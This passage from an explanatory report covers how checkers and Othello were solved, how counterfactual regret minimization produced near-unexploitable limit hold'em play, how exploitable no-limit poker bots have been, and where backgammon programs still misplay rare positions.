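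The manager sent out hundreds of positions at a time. In the final year, an average of 50 computers worked on them. Each computer first ran Chinook on its position for about 15 seconds. If Chinook proved nothing, a second program spent up to 100 seconds on a search guided by proof numbers. The answer could be an exact result, a bound such as "at least a draw", or only an estimate.

Estimates affected the order of the work but not the final proof. At first, the manager treated any position with a large enough estimated advantage as won, so it could quickly complete an outline of the proof. It then raised the threshold in steps and filled in the gaps until no estimates were left. Most of the effort went into these lopsided positions, because the losing side can keep giving away pieces to delay reaching the databases, and the proof must follow every such line. In Scientific American's *Computers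 Solve Checkers*, Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's programmers, called the solver comparatively dumb because champion chess programs also relied on rules of thumb from human play.

Two bounds together show that the starting position is a draw:

- **Black can get at least a draw.** Black moves a piece from square 9 to square 13. White has seven replies, and Black has an answer to each that at least draws.
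- **White can get at least a draw.** One of those seven replies holds Black to a draw. Black has six other first moves, and White has a reply to each that prevents Black from winning.

The team had to examine only 19 openings of three half-moves each to establish this. The forward search covered about $10^{14}$ positions, and its longest line was 154 half-moves. Removing unnecessary work left a tree of 3.3 million positions, many of which still need a further search to reach the databases. The team finished the last branches on April 27, 2007.

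### Checking for errors

A single wrong value in the databases could spread to every position that depends on it. In *Building the Checkers 10-Piece Endgame Databases*, Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues (2004) report a faulty processor, bad memory and a disk crash. At least once a month, a file was damaged when the team copied it over the network. They used checksums to detect such damage, and spent about 40% of the computing time confirming that each new value agreed with the others.

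In 2001, Gil Dodgen and Ed Trice computed the smaller databases independently, and a comparison revealed a few thousand wrong values in Chinook's seven-piece set, which had passed all the team's own tests. A test of whether each value follows from its neighbours cannot detect a group of wrong values that are consistent with one another. Ed Gilbert, who wrote the checkers program KingsRow, later recomputed the larger databases. By 2005 he had confirmed all the nine-piece results and 30% of the ten-piece ones.

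The forward search also had to handle repeated positions, which the proof counts as draws. A stored result may therefore depend on the moves that led to it. If the search reuses a draw after a different sequence of moves, the earlier position may never have occurred, and the draw may be false. The team developed a search method that avoids this error.

The first opening the Chinook team solved was the White Doctor, in which Black starts at a large disadvantage. The game that decided the 1992 match began with this opening. The team thought the proof was complete in August 2004, but then found that it left out some positions in which one side was seven or more pieces ahead, a gap they filled by January 2005. According to the University of Alberta's *Historical News*, they put their solution online and invited players to look for flaws. When they compared it with 428 positions from a classic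 checkers book, they found no contradictions.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that an undetected error would probably not change the overall result, because a wrong value 40 half-moves from the start would have to affect every choice on the way back to the start. This is a good reason to trust that checkers is a draw, but a program that follows the proof could still lose a game because of a single wrong value if an opponent found the right line.

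### What the proof leaves out

Most checkers positions still have no proven value. For 11 of the 19 openings, the researchers showed only that Black cannot win, and Black may be losing some of these. Storing the result of every position would take around a million terabytes, even with excellent compression.

This matters in tournaments, where players find the normal starting position boring and organisers choose the first three half-moves at random. There are 174 distinct openings. The team solved others besides the 19, but a program that relied on the proof could still face an opening the proof does not cover. One of the 19 is a proven loss for Black, so even a perfect player would lose it as Black against a perfect opponent.

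The proof also does not show how to exploit every mistake. If White blunders, a reply that keeps the draw is enough for the proof, even if another reply would win. Even in positions covered by the databases, a program could keep moving between won positions without making progress, because the databases record whether a position is won but not how long the win takes. The team had not seen this happen. One ten-piece win takes 279 half-moves. Gilbert's databases also store the distance to the next irreversible step, which is enough to convert any win, according to a post in the forum thread *Checkers Is Strongly-Solved for 8-pieces*.

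Some draws are much harder to hold than others. The developers programmed Chinook to prefer draws in which a person was likely to make a mistake, and in 1994 it beat Derek Oldbury, then the official world champion, in three games that it had already announced as draws. But in game 26 against Tinsley, it passed up an ending that it had identified as a narrow draw and chose a move with a slightly better estimated score. Schaeffer thought the narrow draw would have given Tinsley more chances to make a mistake.

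A proof about checkers cannot prevent a program from crashing. In game 11 of the 1992 match, a fault in the audience's display shut down Chinook, and the players agreed to a draw. Game 18 was worse for Chinook, which forfeited from a drawn position. The stored proof also contains only the upper part of the tree, about ten million positions. Below that, the solver has to repeat its searches, which take roughly two minutes each. In a fast game, a program would not have time to follow the proof.

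Finally, the result applies to only one set of rules. There are more than 100 variants of checkers, including a popular one on a 10-by-10 board. The proof depends heavily on compulsory captures, which limit the number of replies to check, so the team would have to start again if capturing became optional.

### Othello

In 2007, Schaeffer and colleagues expected Othello to be the next popular game to be solved. Players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each new disc flips any line of opposing discs between it and another disc of the same color. Whoever has more discs at the end wins. The game has about $10^{28}$ possible positions.

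Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, proved that the game is a draw. No game can last longer than 60 moves, because every move fills a square, so a search from the middle of the game can reach the end without a database. The proof went as follows:

1. Takizawa listed all 2,958,551 positions with 50 empty squares, which arise after ten moves, counting mirror images and rotations as the same. Edax, a strong Othello program, estimated the result of each.
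2. Takizawa picked 2,587 of these positions. If the estimates for them were right, the starting position had to be a draw.
3. To check each estimate, a program worked forward to positions with 36 empty squares, and a modified Edax searched those to the end of the game. When a result differed from the estimate, the program added more positions and tried again.

All 2,587 estimates were right. Edax had to solve about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares and examined $1.5 \times 10^{18}$ positions in total. At the speed Takizawa reports, the search would have taken one 3-gigahertz processor core about 1,300 years, but the company Preferred Networks provided a large cluster.

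As in checkers, much of the work went into positions that looked clearly won or lost. Some of these took surprisingly long to solve, and Takizawa suspects that Edax's evaluation function makes large, systematic errors in positions that rarely occur in real games. An adversarial policy would search for errors like these, but they cannot affect the proof, because it relies only on searches that reach the end of the game.

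The resulting player looks up its moves in a table until 36 squares are empty, then uses Edax to calculate the rest. Takizawa thinks the player only just meets the standard for a weak solution, because some of those calculations are very long. It always draws or wins, but it may fail to take advantage of an opponent's blunder. Takizawa proposes the term "semi-strong" for a solution that would always find the best move, and leaves such a solution to future work. Hardware errors are possible, but most of the computers had error-correcting memory, and Takizawa published the data and code so that others can repeat the calculations.

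### Why the method does not reach chess

Chess has far more positions than either game:

| Game | Possible positions | Positions in the forward search | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | $5 \times 10^{20}$ | about $10^{14}$ | Draw |
| Othello | about $10^{28}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{18}$ | Draw |
| Chess | $10^{40}$ to $10^{50}$ | – | Unknown |

A proof needs to cover only a small fraction of a game's positions. If $N$ is the number of possible positions, the checkers search covered about $N^{0.68}$ and the Othello search about $N^{0.65}$. Two games are too few to establish a rule, but if chess followed the same pattern, a proof would need between $10^{26}$ and $10^{34}$ positions. At the speed of the Othello search, covering even the lower number would take one processor core about 90 billion years, or a million cores about 90,000 years. A better method could reduce these figures.

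Databases also help much less in chess. A checkers game reaches the ten-piece databases after 14 captures, and players must capture whenever they can. In game 33 of the 1992 match, Chinook could announce a draw with 18 pieces still on the board. A chess game reaches the seven-piece tablebases only after 25 captures, most of which the players can avoid. Those tablebases contain about ten times as many positions as the checkers databases, but less than one in $10^{25}$ of all chess positions. Takizawa suggests that chess could be the next major game to be weakly solved, but thinks it might take theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster computers.

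## How close to unbeatable is computer poker?

In two-player limit hold'em, where bet sizes are fixed, one program plays so close to perfectly that a person could play against it for a lifetime without reliably detecting its remaining error. In no-limit hold'em, where players choose how much to bet, programs have beaten professionals, but the game is too large for anyone to compute their exact exploitability. Several of the best no-limit programs of 2016 were more exploitable than a player who folds every hand.

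### Why poker players have to mix their actions

Suppose two players reach the last round of betting with 2 chips in the pot. The first player's hand is equally likely to be a sure winner or a sure loser, and the opponent can't tell which. The first player can bet 2 chips or check, in which case the players immediately compare hands. If the first player bets, the opponent can fold and give up the pot, or match the 2 chips.

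The first player should always bet with the winning hand. The result then depends on how often they bluff with the losing one:

| Bluffs with the losing hand | Opponent's best reply | First player's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Always fold | 1 chip |
| Half the time | Folding and calling do equally well | 1.5 chips |
| Always | Always call | 1 chip |

A player who always bluffs or never bluffs is therefore exploitable for half a chip. Whether a player can be exploited depends on how often they bluff compared with how often they bet the winning hand, so no single bluff is a mistake in itself. If they checked some of their winning hands, bluffing half the time would be too often.

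Unlike a chess engine, a poker program can't evaluate a position without knowing how the players reached it, as Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) explain in *DeepStack*. The right response to a bet depends on which hands the opponent is likely to hold. That depends on how the opponent would have played each hand, which depends on what they expect the program to do. A program can therefore be hard to exploit only if its decisions across the whole game are consistent with each other.

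### Counterfactual regret minimization

Most strong poker programs find these mixtures with counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues (2007) introduced in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. The program plays against itself for many rounds. At every decision point, it keeps a running total for each action of how much better that action would have done than the strategy it was using. This total is the action's regret:

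$$R^T(a) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(v^t(a) - \sum_b \sigma^t(b)\,v^t(b)\Big)$$

Here $\sigma^t(b)$ is the probability of action $b$ in round $t$, and $v^t(a)$ is the counterfactual value of action $a$. The counterfactual value is the average result of choosing $a$, weighted by the probability that the cards and the opponent's play would let the player reach that point if the player tried to reach it.

For the next round, the program uses regret matching, which chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets:

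$$\sigma^{T+1}(a) = \frac{\max(R^T(a),0)}{\sum_b \max(R^T(b),0)}$$

If no regret is positive, it chooses each action equally often.

In the example above, take the decision to bluff or check with the losing hand. Checking gains nothing, while a bluff wins 2 chips if the opponent folds and loses 2 if the opponent calls. (The player gets this hand half the time, which scales both regrets equally, so the figures below leave it out.)

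1. In round 1, the player bluffs half the time and the opponent calls a quarter of the time. A bluff is worth 2 × 0.75 − 2 × 0.25 = 1 chip, and the player's mixture averages 0.5. The regrets are 0.5 for bluffing and −0.5 for checking.
2. Only bluffing has a positive regret, so the player always bluffs in round 2. Suppose the opponent now always calls. The player loses 2 chips, and checking would have saved them. The total regrets become 0.5 for bluffing and −0.5 + 2 = 1.5 for checking.
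3. In round 3, the player bluffs with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 1.5) = 25%.

The strategy in any one round can be far from equilibrium, so CFR uses the average over all rounds. After three rounds, the player's average bluffing rate is 58%, compared with 50% at equilibrium. If neither player's average regret exceeds $\varepsilon$, the average strategies form an equilibrium to within $2\varepsilon$. The proven limit on average regret is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

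CFR is practical because it handles each decision point separately. Leduc, the simplified game with a six-card deck, has only 288 decision points but over $10^{86}$ deterministic strategies (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, 2017), too many for any program to keep a regret for each one. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that keeping the regrets low at each decision point also keeps the overall regret low.

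### CFR+

*Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* (Tammelin, Burch and colleagues, 2015) describes a faster variant called CFR+. Its most important change is resetting negative regrets to zero after every round. In the example, the regret for checking would start round 2 at zero instead of −0.5 and finish it at 2, so the player would bluff 20% of the time in round 3.

The reset matters more when the opponent has played the same way for many rounds. If the opponent calls only a quarter of the time for 50 rounds, ordinary CFR gives checking a regret of −49.5. If the opponent then starts calling every time, a player using ordinary CFR keeps bluffing for another 25 rounds before checking at all, while a player using CFR+ starts checking after one.

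CFR+ also updates the two players in turn, visits every decision point in every round instead of a sample, and gives later rounds more weight in the average. Its proven rate of convergence is no better than CFR's, but *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+* (2014) reports that it converged more than ten times faster in practice. *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (2018) found, however, that CFR+ does relatively poorly when some actions are very bad mistakes, and describes a variant that converged faster in every game tested.

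### The limit hold'em solution

In limit hold'em, each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards appear over four rounds of betting. A player can fold, call or raise by a fixed amount. The two-player game has $3.19 \times 10^{14}$ decision points, or $1.38 \times 10^{13}$ after merging those that are identical except for swapped suits.

In January 2015, Bowling and colleagues announced that they had essentially solved this game. They ran CFR+ on the full game, with no simplification that could affect the strategy. The regrets and strategy would have filled 262 terabytes, but compression reduced this to 10.9 terabytes. Each round of CFR+ took an hour on about 4,800 processor cores, and the team ran 1,579 rounds over 68.5 days, using 900 years of processor time.

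Poker researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. A professional aims to win at least 50 mbb per hand from a weaker player. Someone who folds every hand loses an average of 750, because they give up a big blind in half the hands and a small blind, worth half as much, in the others. The final program, Cepheus, has an exploitability of 0.986 mbb per hand. The computation also proved that the dealer has an advantage worth between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb per hand.

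Cepheus uses the strategy from the end of the computation, which turned out to be less exploitable than the average strategy. The convergence proofs cover only the average, so the evidence that Cepheus is nearly optimal comes from measuring its exploitability directly.

### A lifetime of play

The researchers called the game "essentially" solved because a person could not reliably detect so small an error by playing. They imagined someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years, or about 61 million hands, and always makes the best possible reply to Cepheus.

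Luck changes the result of a single hand by about 5 big blinds, measured as a standard deviation. The standard deviation of an average over $n$ hands is $5/\sqrt{n}$, and a result falls at least 1.64 standard deviations below its expected value one time in 20. The threshold is therefore

$$\frac{1.64 \times 5}{\sqrt{200 \times 12 \times 365 \times 70}} \approx 0.00105 \text{ big blinds}$$

or about 1.05 mbb per hand, which the researchers round down to 1. If a strategy's exploitability is lower than this, even a perfect opponent has at least a one-in-20 chance of finishing a lifetime behind. Against Cepheus, that opponent would expect to win about 60,000 big blinds in total, with a standard deviation of 39,000, so the chance of finishing behind is about 6%.

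The argument assumes that the player looks only at winnings. In tests of no-limit poker, AIVAT, a method that corrects for luck, reduced the standard deviation by 85%. If it worked as well here, about 1.6 million hands would be enough, which would take less than two years at the same pace. But AIVAT requires the program's probabilities, and anyone who has the complete strategy can compute its exploitability without playing.

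Limit hold'em, like checkers, is a case of exhaustive computation, although CFR+ may look like learning because the program improves by playing itself. The program stored separate numbers for every decision point and updated all of them in every round of self-play. It had no neural network to generalize from one situation to another, and it doesn't search during play. Unlike the checkers proof, the solution has a small error, but the researchers know exactly how large it is.

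### Winning programs that were easy to exploit

Until 2011, nobody could compute a best response to a strong limit hold'em program. The usual method visits every state of the game, which would have taken ten years at three billion states a second. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) presented a faster method that follows only the public events, the bets and shared cards, and handles all of a player's possible hands together. This saves work because the opponent can't see those hands, so it acts the same way against all of them. The method also sorts hands by strength to compare them quickly and merges equivalent suits. One calculation took just over a day on 72 processors.

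They applied it to programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. Rockhopper was the top-ranked program, and the table gives the others' results against it:

| Program | Result against Rockhopper (mbb per hand) | Exploitability (mbb per hand) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean, runoff version | −3 | 135 |
| Hyperborean, bankroll version | −1 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | – | 300 |
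| GS6 | −37 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 | 422 |

Rockhopper was more than twice as exploitable as either version of Hyperborean, yet it narrowly beat both. PULPO, the second most exploitable program in the table, won the event that rewarded total winnings.

These programs had solved a simplified game, called an abstraction, in which groups of similar hands counted as one. A larger abstraction usually gave a less exploitable program, but solving an abstraction more accurately did not always help. As CFR ran longer, exploitability in the real game fell quickly at first and then slowly rose, even as it kept falling in the abstraction. Johanson and colleagues compare this to overfitting, where a model gets better on its training data and worse on other data.

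Bowling and colleagues later played older programs against Cepheus. The 2009 version of Hyperborean had an exploitability of 441 mbb per hand but lost only 19. The 2008 version had a lower exploitability, 267, but lost 22. Another program, CFR-BR, used the same abstraction as the 2011 Hyperborean and was less exploitable, at 37 compared with 106, but did no better against Cepheus.

So even a nearly perfect opponent won only a small part of what a best response would have. Cepheus doesn't adapt to its opponent, so it profits from another program's mistakes only when they happen to lose chips against its fixed strategy. Johanson and colleagues also thought an opponent without Hyperborean's complete strategy was unlikely to win even the 135 mbb per hand that its exploitability allowed.

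### Local best response in no-limit hold'em

Two-player no-limit hold'em has more than $10^{160}$ decision points in its competition form, far too many to compute an exact best response. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, developed a simpler test called local best response. The tester knows the probability that the program takes each action with each hand, so after every action it can calculate exactly how likely the program is to hold each possible hand. It then picks the action that would do best if nobody bet again.

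If the tester can check or bet, it values a bet of $b$ chips into a pot of $P$ at

$$fP + (1-f)\big[w(P+b) - (1-w)b\big]$$

where $f$ is the probability that the program folds and $w$ is the tester's chance of winning if it doesn't. With 10 chips in the pot, a 10-chip bet, a 40% chance of a fold and a 45% chance of winning after a call, the bet is worth 4 + 0.6 × (9 − 5.5) = 6.1 chips. If the tester's hand wins 59% of the time against all the hands the program might hold, checking is worth 5.9, so the tester bets.

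The tester plays by the rules of poker, so a true best response must win at least as much on average as the tester does. The tester's average winnings are therefore a lower bound on exploitability.

Slumbot and Act1, which placed second and third in the 2016 competition, had lost there by averages of only 12 and 17 mbb per hand. Against the tester, Slumbot lost up to 4,020 mbb per hand and Act1 up to 3,302. Two older versions of Hyperborean lost even more. Lisý and Bowling conclude with 97.5% confidence that every competition program they tested was exploitable for more than 3,180 mbb per hand, over four times what a player would lose by always folding.

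Most of this loss came from grouping hands together. The tester won 4,020 from Slumbot even when it could bet only the size of the pot or all its chips, two bets that such programs almost always include in their abstractions. It won 3,763 when it only checked or called in the first two rounds, but 763 when it had 56 options in every round, because betting early made Slumbot fold before putting much money in the pot.

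The test can also miss large weaknesses. Lisý and Bowling tried it on Full Cards, a program that does not group hands but plans for only two bet sizes, the pot and all-in. When the tester used only those sizes, it lost 536 mbb per hand, although a true best response limited to them would have won 90. With 56 options in the last two rounds, the tester won 2,403. Full Cards had to treat any other bet size as one of those two, which made it easy to exploit.

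### Search and learned values

DeepStack, the program by Moravčík and colleagues, avoids this problem by working out its strategy during play. Before each action, it re-solves the rest of the hand from the current cards and bets. To do this safely, it tracks how likely it is to hold each possible hand, given its earlier actions, and how much the opponent could expect to win with each of theirs. The new strategy must not let the opponent win more than those amounts. *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* (2013) had shown how to re-solve part of a game this way without making the strategy more exploitable, which earlier methods did not guarantee.

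Early in a hand, DeepStack can't solve the rest of the game, so it looks ahead only to the end of the betting round and uses a neural network to estimate what follows. A chess network can give a position a single value, but in poker the value of a hand depends on what else each player might hold. DeepStack's network takes the pot, the shared cards and the probabilities of each player's possible hands as inputs, and returns a value for every possible hand. The researchers trained it on 11 million random situations that they had solved or partly solved.

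They also proved that if the network's errors are below $\varepsilon$ and each solution uses $T$ rounds of CFR, then

$$\text{exploitability} < k_1\varepsilon + \frac{k_2}{\sqrt{T}}$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants that depend on the game. However, DeepStack considers only a few bet sizes so that it can act within about five seconds, and this shortcut voids the guarantee. The proof supports the method but doesn't limit the exploitability of the program that people played.

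In late 2016, DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals and won 492 mbb per hand. These are the local best response results for DeepStack and three other programs:

| Tester's options | Slumbot | Act1 | Full Cards | DeepStack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call only | 522 | 407 | −424 | −428 |
| Pot-sized and all-in bets in the last two rounds | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 | −383 |
| 56 options in the last two rounds | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 | −775 |
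| 56 options in the second round | 1,227 | 847 | 1,008 | −602 |

Each figure is the tester's average win in mbb per hand, so a negative figure means the tester lost. The first two rows are weak evidence for DeepStack, since Full Cards passed those tests too. The last two are more informative because DeepStack, like Full Cards, planned for only a few bet sizes but did not lose when the tester used others. This suggests that solving again from the actual bet fixed the weakness Full Cards had, although Full Cards played with fewer chips. DeepStack relies most on its network in the second round, and the tester found no weakness there either, though a more sophisticated opponent might still find one.

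### No-limit programs up to 2026

The evidence for later no-limit programs comes mainly from wins:

| Program or method | Evidence about exploitability |
|---|---|
| Slumbot and Act1, 2016 versions | Lower bounds of 4,020 and 3,302 mbb per hand |
| DeepStack, 2016 | No weakness found by local best response; the theoretical bound doesn't apply to the fast version |
| Libratus, 2017 | Inferred from wins against four specialists |
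| Depth-limited solving, 2018 | Inferred from wins against two earlier programs |
| Pluribus, 2019 | Inferred from wins in games with more than two players |

Libratus followed a precomputed strategy early in each hand and solved the later part again during play. Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018), in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, found another way to stop a search early. Where the search ends, their program lets the opponent choose among several strategies for the rest of the hand, so its plan has to work against all of them. The program beat two earlier top programs while running on a four-core processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. *Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks* (2020) calls search the key breakthrough behind the wins over humans in no-limit hold'em. But the results from limit hold'em show that wins can reveal little about exploitability.

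*Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) tested another method for finding weaknesses on a newer version of Slumbot, and repeated the local best response test on it. Other recent work aims to win more from weak players. *Beyond Game Theory Optimal* (Yi and Yi, 2025) starts from a strategy close to equilibrium and adjusts it to each opponent. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a program that looks for patterns in an opponent's play over many hands. It also notes that exploitability can be computed exactly for the small games Kuhn and Leduc.

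Players now study with commercial programs called solvers. Pitt (2026), in *More Powerful Than Ever*, reports that one solver, GTO Wizard, can analyze the opening round of betting in nine-player tournament hands in seconds, while a single situation used to take about half an hour. These programs aim for a kind of strategy that PokerNews' *What Is GTO Poker?* (2026) describes as impossible to exploit.

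This is true of an exact equilibrium between two players who compete only with each other. With three or more players, someone who follows an equilibrium strategy can still lose money if two opponents change their play at once, even if those opponents don't mean to cooperate. Tournament prizes create a similar problem, because two players who risk all their chips against each other can both lose expected prize money to players who have already folded.

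## Can backgammon programs be exploited?

The best backgammon programs make smaller errors on average than any human, but they misplay some rare positions badly. Nobody seems to have trained an opponent to steer them into such positions, so it is unknown how much such an opponent could win. Most of these programs combine a neural network with only a few turns of look-ahead, so they depend more on learning than Stockfish does.

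### The game and the doubling cube

The two players move 15 checkers each in opposite directions around a board of 24 points, then remove them, or "bear them off." Two dice determine how far the checkers move. A player who lands on a lone enemy checker hits it and sends it back to the start. Two or more checkers on a point block it, and six blocked points in a row form a full prime, which no enemy checker can cross. The first player to bear off all their checkers wins one point. The win counts double (a gammon) if the loser has borne off nothing, and triple (a backgammon) if the loser also has a checker at the far end of the board.

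Backgammon games played for money use a doubling cube. Before rolling, a player can offer to double the stakes. The opponent can pass, which loses the current stake, or take, after which only the opponent may make the next double. Leaving aside gammons and later doubles, an opponent who would win with probability $p$ averages $2(2p-1)$ times the old stake by taking. Passing costs one stake, so taking is right if $p$ is at least 25%. A position's equity is a player's average winnings from it.

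### How TD-Gammon learned

Temporal-difference learning trains a network on the changes in its own estimates. Tesauro (1992), in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, applied it to backgammon at IBM, and Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes the resulting program. TD-Gammon's network takes the number of checkers on each point and estimates the chances of each result. During self-play, the program tries every legal move and chooses the one that leads to the best estimate. After each move, it changes the network's weights $w$ by

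$$w_{t+1} - w_t = \alpha\,(Y_{t+1} - Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t} \lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k$$

Here $Y_t$ is the estimate at move $t$, replaced by the result at the end of the game. The gradient $\nabla_w Y_k$ measures how each weight affects the estimate at move $k$, $\alpha$ sets the size of the step, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the change affects earlier estimates. If White's estimated chance of winning rises from 60% to 70% after a move, the network learns to rate the earlier position a little higher. Over many games, the final results shape the estimates for early positions. Strehl (2026) notes in *PureTD* that Tesauro later used $\lambda = 0$, which adjusts only the latest estimate, because it worked about as well with half the computation.

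Tesauro tested three versions against leading human players:

| Version | Training games | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 300,000 | Lost 13 points in 51 games |
| 2.0 | 800,000 | Lost 7 points in 38 games |
| 2.1 | 1,500,000 | Lost 1 point in 40 games |

These results are less precise than they look. The error margins in Strehl's matches between modern programs imply that the score of a single game has a standard deviation of about 3 points. If the same was true here, luck alone would typically shift the total of 40 games by about 19 points.

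Version 1.0 compared only the positions after its own moves. The next two versions also averaged over the opponent's 21 possible rolls, assuming the best reply to each, and a later version looked another turn ahead. Some programmers call the simplest setting "0-ply" and others call it "1-ply", so the depths below count the turns a program looks ahead after its own move.

Tesauro and Galperin (1996), in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, found that looking one turn ahead reduced TD-Gammon's average error from 0.0120 to 0.00843 points per move. They also tested rollouts, in which a program plays out each candidate move many times with simulated dice and compares the average results. Two very simple networks lost heavily to TD-Gammon without look-ahead, but when they used rollouts, they played about as well as it did.

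### Programs since TD-Gammon

GNU Backgammon, a free program, uses three networks of about 30,000 weights each. One handles races, in which the two sides have passed each other and can no longer hit. Another handles "crashed" positions, in which most of a player's checkers are out of play deep in their own home board, and the third handles everything else. Open Sage, released in 2026, has 21 networks. The training method of eXtreme Gammon, a commercial program that many players use to check their games, is unpublished.

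Most of these programs estimate the result without a doubling cube, then use formulas that Rick Janowski published in 1993 to adjust for it. The cube can also change which move is best. Strehl gives a position in which running with two checkers wins 71% of games and attacking wins 68%. Running also wins more gammons and loses fewer, but it is 0.067 points worse when the cube is taken into account. Strehl's own program, PureTD, learns cube decisions through self-play along with everything else. It won by 0.015 points a game against a similar network that used Janowski's formulas.

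Strehl trained PureTD in many stages over several months, but also gives a simpler recipe that trains a network of about the same strength from scratch in about 250 million games, or roughly 70 hours on one workstation. In three other programs from 2026, including Open Sage, self-play stopped improving the networks too early, so the developers used GNU Backgammon to produce training targets. Networks trained this way may inherit GNU Backgammon's misjudgments, so agreement between programs is weaker evidence that they are right than it seems.

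Near the end of a game, a program can look up exact results. GNU Backgammon supports two kinds of bear-off database. A two-sided database gives the exact equity for each combination of the two players' checkers. If each player has at most eight checkers left, all in their home board, each side has 3,003 possible arrangements, for about nine million combinations. A one-sided database treats each player separately and is much smaller, but its results are approximate because the move that bears off fastest on average is not always the one most likely to win.

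Programs can play some smaller games perfectly. Hypergammon, in which each player has three checkers, has 7,959,904 positions, and Hugh Sconyers solved it in 1991. To solve it, a program starts with a guess for each position's equity and recalculates every equity from the positions that can follow, until the numbers stop changing. It has to repeat the calculation, rather than work backwards once from the end, because hits can bring back earlier positions. GNU Backgammon includes a tool that does this for hypergammon with the doubling cube. Chow (2020) computed exact equities for an even smaller game with one checker each and a single die. The player who goes first has an equity of about 0.261, which drops to 0.030 if they double before rolling.

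The full game has over $10^{20}$ positions by Tesauro's estimate, roughly as many as checkers. But the checkers proof could skip most positions because it needed only one good answer to each move. Calculating an exact equity in backgammon requires averaging over all 21 rolls at every turn, so a solver could skip far fewer positions.

### Error rates

Players measure errors with eXtreme Gammon's Performance Rating (PR), which is 500 times the average equity lost per unforced decision. A PR of 1 means an average loss of 0.002 points. The Backgammon Masters Awarding Body gives its Grand Master title for a PR of 4 or lower, and Super Grand Master for 2.5 or lower, which only two living players hold. Strehl had eXtreme Gammon grade 1,000 games that each program played against itself:

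| Program | No look-ahead | One turn | Two turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| PureTD | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Open Sage | 2.11 | 1.24 | 0.40 |
| GNU Backgammon | 2.21 | 1.25 | 0.51 |

So even GNU Backgammon without look-ahead meets the standard for the highest human title. Looking two turns ahead removes about three-quarters of its errors. PureTD, playing without look-ahead, won 0.085 points a game from GNU Backgammon without look-ahead and 0.027 when GNU Backgammon looked one turn ahead, but lost 0.021 when GNU Backgammon looked two turns ahead. Programs are still improving. BGBlitz (2026), the website of another program, reports that a new network lowered that program's PR by 0.3 to 0.5.

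These ratings depend on eXtreme Gammon's own evaluations, because nobody knows the exact equities. *Which Backgammon Program Is Strongest?* describes a 2010 study in which Michael Depreli had four programs analyze 500 games, and volunteers rolled out the 4,903 positions where the programs disagreed. A second team repeated the rollouts with a newer version of eXtreme Gammon and found a total of 6.3 points of error in the original rollouts. The newer version's best playing setting had only 4.2 points of error, but the comparison favored it because the same program produced the new reference. Depreli's method also missed any position in which all four programs chose the same wrong move.

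Even two careful rollouts can give different results. Backgammon Galaxy, a playing site, tested programs on 1,721 positions in which its users had blundered. Long rollouts by GNU Backgammon and eXtreme Gammon differed by an average of 0.017 points, about ten times PureTD's average loss per decision. The comparison is loose, because an error that affects two moves equally doesn't change which one looks better. But Strehl also found a position where the programs clearly differed on the best move. PureTD's larger networks favored hitting, but in eXtreme Gammon's rollout, hitting was a blunder that lost at least 0.2 points. PureTD's rollout favored hitting by about 0.1 points.

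### Back games and containment

In a back game, a player who is far behind holds two or more points deep in the opponent's home board and waits to hit a late shot. Chow (2017), in *AlphaZero*, a forum thread, lists three areas where eXtreme Gammon and GNU Backgammon were still weak:

- "superbackgames", extreme back games with as many as nine checkers back
- complicated containment play, where a few scattered checkers try to trap the opponent's last ones
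- rolling a prime all the way around the board

In a 2015 match, eXtreme Gammon made several moves that its opponent thought no decent player would consider.

Programs rarely reach such positions in self-play, because a player who plays well usually avoids them. Training on them deliberately can weaken a program elsewhere. Chow confirms another player's recollection that eXtreme Gammon's developer said he could make a version that was much stronger in these areas but weaker in normal play. Developers of earlier programs had already tried to improve play in such positions. Silver reported in *Snowie 4* (2002) that a new version of the program Snowie was much better than the previous one at back games and battles between two primes.

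Look-ahead can miss the right move in these positions too. GNU Backgammon first ranks all moves without look-ahead, then uses look-ahead only on the top-ranked ones. In one unusual position, its default settings left the best move in 49th place because the first stage kept only 16 moves for deeper analysis. When a user raised the limit to 50, four turns of look-ahead put that move first, 0.026 points ahead of the move the program had preferred. This resembles Stockfish's late move reductions, except that GNU Backgammon did not return to the dropped move, however far ahead it looked.

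A low PR is weak evidence that a program lacks such weaknesses. Suppose a program loses 0.3 points in a type of position that accounts for one decision in 100,000. The error adds 0.0015 to its PR, far less than the margin of error in Strehl's tests, but an opponent who could reach such a position in every game would gain 0.3 points each time.

Strehl checked whether a different opponent changed the results. PureTD's PR was 0.86 in games against GNU Backgammon and 0.80 against itself, a difference within the margin of error. But GNU Backgammon was designed to play well, not to steer PureTD into a back game. In 2017 Chow wrote that exploiting an opponent's weaknesses was relatively unexplored, and suggested that a future program might play eXtreme Gammon many times, discover that its opponent has trouble with superbackgames, and aim for them.

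### What the dice do

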